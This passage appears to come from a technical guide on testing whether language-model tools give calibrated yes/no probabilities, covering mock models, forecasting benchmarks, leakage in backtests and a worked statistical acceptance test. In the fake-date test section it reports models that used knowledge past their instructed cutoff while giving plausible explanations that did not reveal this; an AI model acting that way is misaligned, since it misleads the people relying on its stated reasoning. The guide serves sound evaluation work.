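| 0.8 and 0.4, leaning towards "yes" | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 and 0.7, with "yes" and "no" swapped | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, uninformative | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

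The last mock's answers are calibrated, so it should pass a test that measures only calibration. To reject it, the developer also has to require a minimum AUROC or compare its answers with the best constant answer.

The mock should return its numbers in the provider's format, so that they pass through the whole tool. To give "yes" a probability of 0.9, it can return logprobs of −0.105 for "Yes" and −2.303 for "No". If the developer passes 0.9 directly to the scoring code, she won't notice if the parser swaps the two answers.

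One run isn't enough, because the outcomes are random. With 1,000 questions, even the mock that returns the true probabilities has an average ECE of about 0.016. A test that requires an ECE below 0.01 would fail this mock about three times in four. The developer should repeat the simulation many times with new outcomes, and count how often the test fails the calibrated mock and how often it passes a faulty one. By gradually reducing the faulty mock's error, she can also find which errors the test is likely to miss.

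A test that passes all these checks is ready for a live model. The simulation can't predict what it will find there.

### Keeping made-up answers out of the results

Every stored answer needs a label that marks it as live, recorded, mock or failed. For a recording, the label should include the date. The code that makes the call should set the label, because the provider and model names in a reply can be misleading. For example, harn_vm returns the original provider and model names when it replays a recorded answer, and zeph-llm lets a test give its mock any provider name.

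Some software already stores part of this information. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, Inspect's record of a reply has separate fields for the model, any fallback model that produced the answer, and an error message after a refusal. A developer could store the source label in the record's general field for additional data.

If a call fails or the parser can't read the reply, the tool should leave the probability empty rather than fill in a default. The software can help by raising an error instead of returning filler text. langchain-contrib's *Dummy LLM* raises an error whenever a program calls it, which is useful in tests that aren't supposed to use a model. harn_vm raises an error if it is replaying prepared answers and none matches the prompt. zeph-llm's mock instead returns "mock response" once its prepared replies run out, so the eleventh call in a test with ten replies gets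 this filler text. Inspect can raise an error on refusals, but this setting is off by default.

Reports should list failures separately and by type. For the example with 40% failures, a report could list 1,000 questions asked, 600 answers with an ECE of 0.20, 310 calls that hit a rate limit and 90 unreadable replies. The tool can repeat the calls that hit a rate limit, since those questions never reached the model. Unreadable replies and refusals are part of the model's behaviour and may be more common on hard questions, so leaving them out can make the model look better than it is. The model got 420 of the 600 answers right, so its accuracy on all 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on how it would have done on the 400 that failed.

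The script that writes the report should stop if it finds an answer labelled as a mock. Mock and live answers can end up in the same evaluation, as in an example in Judge LLM's documentation that runs the mock and a Gemini model side by side. Judge LLM's results record each run's provider type, so a script can separate the two. The developer can test the check by adding one mock answer to 1,000 live ones and confirming that the script produces no report. The tool also shouldn't switch to a mock by itself when an API key is missing, because a wrong server setting would then replace every live answer with a made-up one.

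## Yes/no forecasts scored against real events

Labels can show that every answer came from a live model, but a calibration test also needs outcomes, which don't exist yet when a forecast is made. A developer whose tool in March gives the tram line a 75% chance of approval has to wait until July for the council's decision, and even then she has only one outcome to test against.

### What changes when the event lies in the future

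The provider may replace the model before enough outcomes have arrived to score its forecasts. Questions that resolve within days give faster results, but they don't show how well the tool forecasts next year's events.

Related questions also tend to resolve together. Suppose a tool gives 80% to each of 20 questions that all depend on one party winning an election. Either all 20 events happen or none does, so the observed frequency will be 100% or 0%, even if 80% was a reasonable forecast. In the tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers gave some questions less weight for this reason.

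Good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to forecasts. A quiz question has a settled answer, and the model is uncertain only about whether it knows that answer. A future event can remain uncertain even given everything that can be known today, so the model has to estimate how often events of this kind happen, which a quiz doesn't test. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Introducing FORECAST* that absolute certainty about such an event is undesirable even if the forecast turns out to be right.

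The share of "yes" outcomes can differ too. In the Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved "no", so a recalibration fitted on a quiz with equal numbers of yes and no answers could give probabilities that are too high. The model's knowledge also goes out of date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a benchmark on which performance on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data grew older.

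The share of "yes" outcomes also changes the Brier score of the best constant answer, which is 0.09 if 10% of the events happen and 0.25 if half do. A tool that scores 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second looks better in the first, but it beats the constant answer only in the second. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the best constant answer on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. When it compares two models with each other, it uses only the questions that both answered.

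### ForecastBench

*Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% on yes/no questions from a live tournament. Newer systems do far better and are now usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench makes this comparison on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with economic and other statistics, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the organisers reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from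 the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time.

This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation to newer questions. The institute plans a new round with them in autumn 2026. Early results can also change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was in April. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the result.

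The leaderboard uses a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. These three points fit the formula

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

In July 2026, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gave an index of 69.3 for superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model, Foresight-v3. By this formula, the Brier scores are about 0.094 and 0.104, although ForecastBench also adjusts for question difficulty.

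On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. These questions often concern one-off events, so they may test judgement better than questions about statistics. However, entrants can receive the current market price, and a tool could score well by copying it. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would forecast an event without a market price, such as a council vote.

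The institute's July report compares accuracy but gives no separate measure of calibration, so a developer can't tell from the ranking how well calibrated a system is.

### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus tested 173 bots on 297 questions between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combined their forecasts and compared them with the combined forecasts of the professionals.

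For each question, the comparison uses

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave a 60% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −15.4.

The average score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so neither team was clearly better. On average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03 and the difference was about 18%. On the 63 yes/no questions alone, the 2026 score was −2.51.

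These scores combine calibration and discrimination, so they don't measure how well calibrated the bots were. *AI Forecasting in 2026* summarises a separate analysis that applied Platt scaling to forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The raw probabilities were therefore systematically off, but the direction of the error isn't reported in the summary.

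In a survey of bot makers, 38% of the autumn 2025 prize winners kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum, and these winners tended to score better than the others. Changing a forecast from 0.99 to 0.95 worsens the log score by 0.04 if the event happens and improves it by 1.61 if it doesn't, so a cap at 0.95 improves the average score on events forecast at 0.99 when fewer than 97.5% of them happen. The survey result is consistent with overconfidence at the extremes, but the winners who used caps may also have built better bots in other ways.

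Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt at a standard and a higher level of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level.

### Prediction markets and sports

Studies outside these tournaments focus more on calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, which the paper compares with 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters. The superforecasters also had a low ECE of 0.03 to 0.05, and the paper concludes that the models' main weakness is calibration. But the human figures come from similar questions, not the same ones, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

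*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with betting odds on all 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the odds, but their calibration differed sharply. Two tools that usually pick the same winner can therefore need different corrections to their probabilities.

Calibration may also depend on the topic. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 market questions from January to July 2025, split evenly across six topics. GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitics questions, with a reported Brier score of 0.14 and an ECE of 0.09, but on only 52% of the sports questions, with a reported Brier score of 0.28 and an ECE of 0.26. However, with 25 questions per topic, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE of 0.15.

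There is also a problem with the scores. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. This is impossible if the model always answers with the option it considers more likely. Each correct answer then adds at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score can't be higher than

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

The prompt asked for "YES" or "NO" and a confidence, but the Brier formula in the paper needs the probability of "yes". The most likely explanation is that the scoring code used the confidence as that probability even when the answer was "no". A correct "no" with 90% confidence would then add a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.01. The same mistake may have distorted the other Brier scores and ECEs in the paper, including GPT-5's, so it is impossible to judge from them whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. The accuracy figures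 don't depend on the confidence, so this mistake wouldn't affect them.

News can raise or lower a model's forecasting accuracy. With up to ten news snippets per question, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. In one case, a model had to predict whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines about a likely increase, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence.

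Even a score called a Brier score may not use outcomes in the usual way. Yuan and colleagues compare the model's confidence with a target calculated from human forecasts. If P is the probability the human crowd gave to what actually happened, the target is

1 / (1 + exp(−log₂(P / 0.5))).

When the crowd is certain and right, P is 1 but the target is 0.73. A model that is also certain and right gets a score of (1 − 0.73)² = 0.07, instead of the ordinary Brier score of 0. These scores measure how close a model is to the transformed crowd forecast, so a developer can't use them as evidence of calibration.

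### Testing on past events

To avoid waiting for outcomes, a developer can backtest the tool on events that have already happened. But the model may have learned the outcome during training or may find it through search, in which case the test measures memory or reading instead of forecasting. Suppose the tool has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions it has to forecast. If it finds the answer to one question in five and gives the right outcome a probability near 1, its score improves to about 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

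Limiting the search to older articles helps but doesn't remove the problem. Karkar and Chopra set a latest publication date for their news search and still found later articles, which they removed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a backtest in which 1.65% of the search results leaked information. If a tool reads 30 results per question and leaks occur independently, 39% of the questions have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true share lower.

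The AIA system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. It scored 0.100 in a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that 64 markets were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. The live test is better protected against leaks, but the system has been compared with superforecasters only on past events.

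Another approach is to hide the details that identify an event. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, did this for 24 past events and had a model forecast them by building branching timelines. Adding the branches improved the Brier score from 0.282 (worse than always answering 0.5) to 0.214, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Wen and Gui also warn that hiding details only partly controls leakage.

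Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't work well either. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to pretend not to know the outcome.

### Fake-date tests

In the Bank of Russia working paper *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a way to check whether a model follows such an instruction. They give the model the same economic figures twice, once with the real date and once with a future date. If the model uses only those figures and general knowledge from before the cutoff, the date should not change its answer.

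In the first test, the cutoff is three years before the real date. One pair of prompts looks like this:

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, except the figures below | The same |
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| US interest rate, growth and inflation | 3.0%, 3.6% and 3.5% | The same |
| Question | What will the interest rate be on 15 May 2006? | What will it be on 15 February 2031? |

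A model that knows what happened in 2005 and 2006 can use that knowledge to answer the first question but not the second. If its answers differ, this suggests lookahead bias, the use of information from after the cutoff.

The second test moves the cutoff to the real date, 15 May 2005 in this example, so the model may now use everything it knows about the preceding years. This can reveal a further problem, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model's training data may describe the months before a past date in great detail but contain almost nothing about the months before a live forecast. Even without lookahead, a backtest would then make the model look better informed than it will be in use. If a model has already failed the first test, failing the second can't show which of the two biases is responsible.

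Eliseev and Seleznev tested three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, they asked for the interest rate, inflation and growth one year ahead, and collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one.

They compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value, between the two sets' shares of forecasts at or below that value. If 70% of the real-date forecasts and 20% of the fake-date forecasts are at or below 2%, the gap at 2% is 0.50. They used random shuffles to estimate how large a gap chance would produce, as in the tests of hosts. Because 80 dates give 80 opportunities for a false alarm, they multiplied the smallest p-value by 80.

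All three models failed both tests on all three variables. Differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. With figures from November 2008, the models gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one, usually because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events after the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1's did so less openly and gave plausible economic reasons, but they drew different conclusions from the same figures under the fake date. Reading a model's explanation is therefore not enough to rule out leakage.

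When given figures from May 2021, the models forecast higher growth under the real date because they recognised the recovery from the pandemic. In the second test, Qwen3's explanation for an inflation forecast dated August 2008 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model might also fail the test because it reacts to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. The date usually mattered much less than in the main tests. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the season, but the large differences remained when the real and fake dates were in the same month. Passing the test wouldn't rule out leakage either, because a model could use later knowledge in both versions and reach the same forecast.

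The experiment used numerical forecasts and didn't include reasoning models. A developer could adapt it to a yes/no tool by asking whether the interest rate will be above 4% in a year and comparing the average probabilities for the two dates. This works only for questions that make sense at any date. Moving a question about a named politician or the tram vote to 2030 would change the event.

### Consistency checks before the outcome

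A developer can check live forecasts for contradictions without waiting for outcomes. The check that an event and its opposite add up to one, described earlier, is the simplest example. Others use several related events. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens).

Suppose a tool gives a 60% chance that the council approves the tram line, and a 50% chance that construction starts this year if the council approves it. The chance of both should be 60% × 50% = 30%. If the tool gives 45% when asked about both together, at least one of its three numbers must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

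Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One of their measures is the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, the kind of bet described earlier. They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, a threshold that corresponds to giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Under their market rules, the tram forecasts allow a profit of about 0.024, so the forecasts would fail.

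Violations were common. Forecasts from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule for conditional probabilities in 41% of cases built from forecasting-site questions and 66% of those built from news articles.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy by comparing these violations with Brier scores for about a dozen combinations of model and prompt. The questions, 242 from forecasting sites and 1,000 from news articles, all had outcomes in mid-2024. A correlation of 1 would mean that Brier scores rise in a perfect straight line with violations, while 0 would mean no linear relationship.

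| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the tram example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, based on how far the forecasts are from what random sampling would produce, gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all rules combined. Some of this relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. But error rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the checks seem to add some information beyond general ability.

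The conditional-probability rule is the most promising because it did well on both sets. The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, did not predict accuracy on the news questions. The exact correlations may not hold for current models, because there were so few forecasters and all were from 2024.

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One that always answers 50% gives the same probability when a question is reworded, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one. It fails the conditional-probability rule, because it gives 50% to two events both happening when its other answers imply 25%. But wrong forecasts can satisfy that rule too. If a tool gives a project a 90% chance of approval, a 90% chance of construction once approved and an 81% chance of both, its answers are consistent even if councils approve only a third of such projects.

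Making forecasts consistent with each other doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the contradictions a trader could exploit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

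## A calibration test worked from start to finish

Consistency checks can find contradictions before any outcomes exist, but a developer needs outcomes to test whether events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The developer can't assume that the model's maker has checked this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

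This example uses an invented tool that answers yes/no questions about a company's supplier contracts, such as "Does this contract renew automatically?" The results are also invented, but a real test would use the same calculations.

### The use and the tolerable error

The company wants the tool to settle a question without a lawyer when it is confident enough. A lawyer's check costs 10 euros, and a wrong answer costs 50 euros on average. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is 50 × 0.20 = 10 euros, the same as the check. The company therefore skips the check when the probability of "yes" is at least 0.80 or at most 0.20.

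Suppose that answers at 0.80 are right only 75% of the time. Each one then costs, on average, 50 × 0.25 = 12.50 euros in mistakes, which is 2.50 euros more than a check. The company decides to accept this loss but nothing larger, so its tolerable error, or equivalence margin, is 5 percentage points. This margin applies only where the company acts on the answer without a check. Between 0.20 and 0.80 a lawyer checks anyway, so an error there does less damage.

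A 5-point margin would be too wide for some uses. If a tool acts only on answers at 99%, that margin would allow 6% of them to be wrong instead of 1%. Typical tolerances in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) range from 1 to 5 points.

The developer also requires that the Brier score be lower than that of the best constant answer, and that at most 2% of the questions end in a failed call or an unreadable reply. She writes all of this down before the test.

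### Choosing and splitting the questions

She draws the questions at random from those staff asked last year, so that easy and hard ones appear in their usual proportions. A public set of contract questions would be cheaper, but the model may have seen the answers in training, and its contracts may be of a different kind.

Two lawyers then answer each question without seeing the tool's answer. Their mistakes matter most at extreme probabilities. If 3% of the lawyers' answers are wrong, a tool whose 99% answers are right 99% of the time will seem to be right only 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 96% of the time, so the lawyers' mistakes alone make it look overconfident by 3 points.

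The developer puts 1,000 questions in a recalibration set and the rest in a test set. She splits them by contract, so that no contract has questions in both sets. Otherwise the correction could fit peculiarities of contracts that also appear in the test set, and the test score would be misleadingly good.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the tool says 80% and the true frequency is 75%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses a standard formula to plan tests of this kind (*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, 2026):

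n = (1.96 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁)² / δ²

Here δ is the gap between the stated probability p₀ and the true frequency p₁, σ₀ is √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and σ₁ is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. With σ₀ = 0.40 and σ₁ = 0.433, the result is

n = (0.784 + 0.364)² / 0.05² ≈ 527.

If the true frequency is 85% instead, the formula gives 470. The developer therefore needs about 500 answers near 0.80. The number changes a great deal with the size of the gap:

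| Stated probability | True frequency | Answers needed near that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70% | 137 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 527 |
| 0.80 | 78% | 3,204 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 185 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 782 |

According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), researchers who evaluate language models rarely plan sample sizes this way, and usually use however many questions a dataset has. The paper also warns that the textbook formula can be inaccurate at the sample sizes it produces. In this example, an exact binomial test with 527 answers has a power of about 77%, so a few dozen more answers would be sensible.

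These are only the answers near one level, so the test needs more questions in total. When the developer ran the recalibration set, about 20% of the answers came out near 0.80, so she plans for 3,000 test questions and expects 600 answers near that level.

If lawyers' time is the main cost, she can run the tool on many more questions and have the lawyers label only a random sample of the answers with probabilities near 0.20 and 0.80. Choosing answers by their probability doesn't bias the calibration test, because the test compares outcomes among answers with similar probabilities. To calculate an ECE for the whole tool, she would then have to weight each group by its share of all the answers, not its share of the labelled ones.

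### Why a calibrated tool has a positive ECE

It might seem simpler to require an ECE below 0.05, but chance alone can push ECE above that limit. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin has 20 answers, and its observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20). The average distance from the true value is about 0.80 standard errors, whether the frequency comes out too high or too low. For probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.39. The expected ECE is therefore

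0.80 × 0.39 / √20 = 0.07.

For other sizes, it is about 0.31 × √(number of bins / number of answers). With ten bins, this gives 0.03 for 1,000 answers and 0.01 for 10,000. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, so much of its best models' ECE of 0.07 to 0.09 may be noise. The formula is only a rough guide there, because those models' answers weren't evenly spread and each model answered every question three times.

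Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers, 15 bins and the confidence scores of a real image classifier. The measured ECE was systematically too high. They found this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it can hide an improvement. Chance may account for most of the measured gap in a well-calibrated tool, but not in a badly calibrated one.

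The bias also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and shows that it shrinks as accuracy rises, for models that are right at least half the time. So if two tools are equally well calibrated, the more accurate one can have the lower ECE on the same number of questions.

### Freezing, running and scoring

The developer fits the recalibration on a separate set. She then freezes the prompt, parser, model, host and settings, and records them as described in earlier sections. She also decides in advance how to group the answers and handle failed calls, because choosing these after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass.

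During the run, she checks that every answer has the label "live". Of 3,025 questions, 25 (0.8%) end in unreadable replies, which is within the limit. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the tool gives only five different probabilities:

| Probability of "yes" | Answers | "Yes" outcomes expected | "Yes" outcomes observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 45 | 54 | 6.0% |
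| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 106 | 21.2% |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 141 | 47.0% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 480 | 474 | 79.0% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 651 | 93.0% |

The ECE is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated tool with these answers would have an average ECE of 0.011, and would score 0.015 or higher by chance in roughly one test out of eight. The Brier score is 0.118, far better than the 0.249 of the best constant answer.

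### Testing each group and all groups together

If the tool is calibrated, the number of "yes" outcomes in a group follows a binomial distribution. For 700 answers at 0.95, the number should fall between about 653 and 676 in 95% of tests. The observed 651 is just outside that range. With only 20 answers at 0.80, anything from 12 to 19 "yes" outcomes would be acceptable, so the developer can learn very little from small groups.

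Testing several groups creates several chances of a false alarm. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five groups, each test uses a 1% level. The lower limit at 0.95 then drops from 653 to about 649, so the observed 651 no longer falls below it. The correction also makes each test weaker, so the tests can miss small errors that occur in several groups at once.

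The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines the groups into one number. For each group, it compares the observed "yes" outcomes O with the expected number E:

H = Σ (O − E)² / (n p(1 − p))

where n is the number of answers in the group and p is their average probability. In the example,

H = 1.89 + 0.45 + 1.08 + 0.38 + 5.89 = 9.7.

The developer compares this with a chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a sum gets by chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) gives its degrees of freedom as the number of groups minus two. That suits the test's original purpose of checking a logistic regression on the data used to fit it. On a separate test set, the probabilities haven't been fitted to the outcomes, so the developer should use the full number of groups. With five groups, the limit at the 5% level is 11.1, so 9.7 passes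 (p = 0.08). With ten groups, subtracting two would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

Squaring the differences removes their direction, so the test can't distinguish consistent overconfidence from scattered errors of the same size. The test also misses errors that cancel out within a group. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) adds that the arbitrary choice of bins can make the result unstable.

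### Spiegelhalter's Z

Spiegelhalter's Z needs no bins. It compares the Brier score with the score that a calibrated tool would expect from the same probabilities. A calibrated answer at p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the actual squared error leaves a simple product:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Z adds up these differences and divides by their standard deviation under calibration:

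Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √( Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

With many independent answers, a calibrated tool's Z is approximately standard normal, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of tests. In the example, Z = 27.9 / 11.2 = 2.5, which is outside this range (p = 0.01). Events happened slightly too often at 0.05 and 0.20 and not often enough at 0.80 and 0.95, so the tool is a little overconfident at both ends. Z adds these errors together, which is why it rejects calibration here although the Hosmer–Lemeshow test didn't.

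Other errors cancel out in Z. Suppose the tool gives equal numbers of answers at 0.20 and 0.80, but the events happen 15% and 75% of the time. Its probabilities are 5 points too high at both levels. The factor 1 − 2p is 0.6 at 0.20 and −0.6 at 0.80, so the weighted errors add up to zero and Z will usually miss the bias. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) says more generally that Z, like the Brier score, assesses calibration only globally.

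*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that the factor is zero at 0.5 and describes the adjustment as symmetric around that value. Answers at 0.5 therefore add nothing to Z. If every answer is 0.5, Z is 0/0, which is undefined. If the code replaces an undefined Z with 0, a tool that defaults to 0.5 when a call fails would pass even if every call failed.

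### Consistency bars on a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram can show the direction of the errors, and consistency bars show which ones chance could explain. To draw the bars, the developer keeps the tool's probabilities and simulates new outcomes, so that a question answered at 0.80 comes out "yes" with probability 0.80. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, computes the frequency of "yes" at each stated probability each time, and draws a bar over the middle 95% of the results. At 0.95, the bar runs from about 93.3% to 96.6%, and the observed 93.0% falls just below it.

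The bars show what a calibrated tool would produce, so they lie around the diagonal. A confidence interval lies around the observed frequency and shows which true frequencies fit the data.

Each bar usually applies to a single point. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses bands that contain 90% of the curves from a calibrated forecast at each point, so even a perfectly calibrated tool will fall outside a 90% bar at about one point in ten. The diagram also depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots the same rain forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins, and recommends using isotonic regression to choose the bins.

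### Better estimates of ECE

A developer can use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the ECE is. She draws 3,000 answers at random from her 3,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the ECE. She repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that this method treats the tool as fixed. If she had fitted the recalibration on the test set, she would have to refit it in every repetition.

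The bootstrap is unreliable for tools that are nearly calibrated. Sun and colleagues found that its intervals contain the true calibration error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. One reason is that resampling adds more chance variation to an estimate that chance has already pushed up. Their own interval accounts for this, but it applies to the squared version of ECE.

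A debiased ECE subtracts the part that chance is likely to have added. For each group with observed frequency f and average probability p, the squared version uses

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

In the example, the square root of the average squared gap is 0.016 without the correction and 0.005 with it. The corrected average can be negative, in which case the developer should report zero instead of taking the square root.

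Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased version works better for perfectly calibrated models, while their own method, ECE-sweep, works better for miscalibrated ones. ECE-sweep increases the number of bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising with the probabilities. They also recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. A developer using the usual ECE to choose among three recalibration methods would have picked the best one for three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven using ECE-sweep.

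A smoothed ECE avoids jumps at bin edges by comparing each answer with a weighted average of those nearby, but the width of the neighbourhood matters as much as the number of bins did. *V-ECE* (2026) addresses the bias by estimating the correction on one part of the data and measuring the improvement on another. A poor estimate then makes the calibration error look too small instead of too large, which is more dangerous in an acceptance test.

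Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE is impossible to estimate reliably in many practical cases. They propose a measure that checks calibration over whole intervals of probabilities. For the contract tool, the interval from 0.80 to 1 would be a natural choice, because the company treats all answers in that range alike.

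### Why passing a test doesn't prove calibration

All these tests assume that the tool is calibrated and reject that assumption only if the data give strong evidence against it, which a small test rarely does. If answers at 0.80 are right 75% of the time, an exact binomial test detects the error about 21% of the time with 100 answers and about 4% of the time with 20. A developer could therefore get a miscalibrated tool to pass by testing it on fewer answers.

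Even a large test can miss a small error. In simulations of predicted averages, *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) found that a test with 50,000 observations detected slight miscalibration only about 60% of the time.

With enough data, the opposite problem appears, and the test rejects a tool for errors too small to matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues built three models that predict low birth weight and checked them on a million US births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three, with p-values of essentially zero. But a doctor could still use one of the models, because a 95% confidence band put the true risk for babies with a predicted risk of 5% between 4.6% and 6.7%.

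The solution is to reverse the burden of proof. The developer assumes that the error is larger than the margin, and accepts the tool only if the data rule this out. In practice, she computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap at each level,

gap ± 1.645 × √(f(1 − f)/n),

and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a tool with an error at or beyond the margin passes at most about 5% of the time.

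| Probability | Gap in points | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.0 | −0.3 to +2.3 | Yes |
| 0.20 | +1.2 | −1.8 to +4.2 | Yes |
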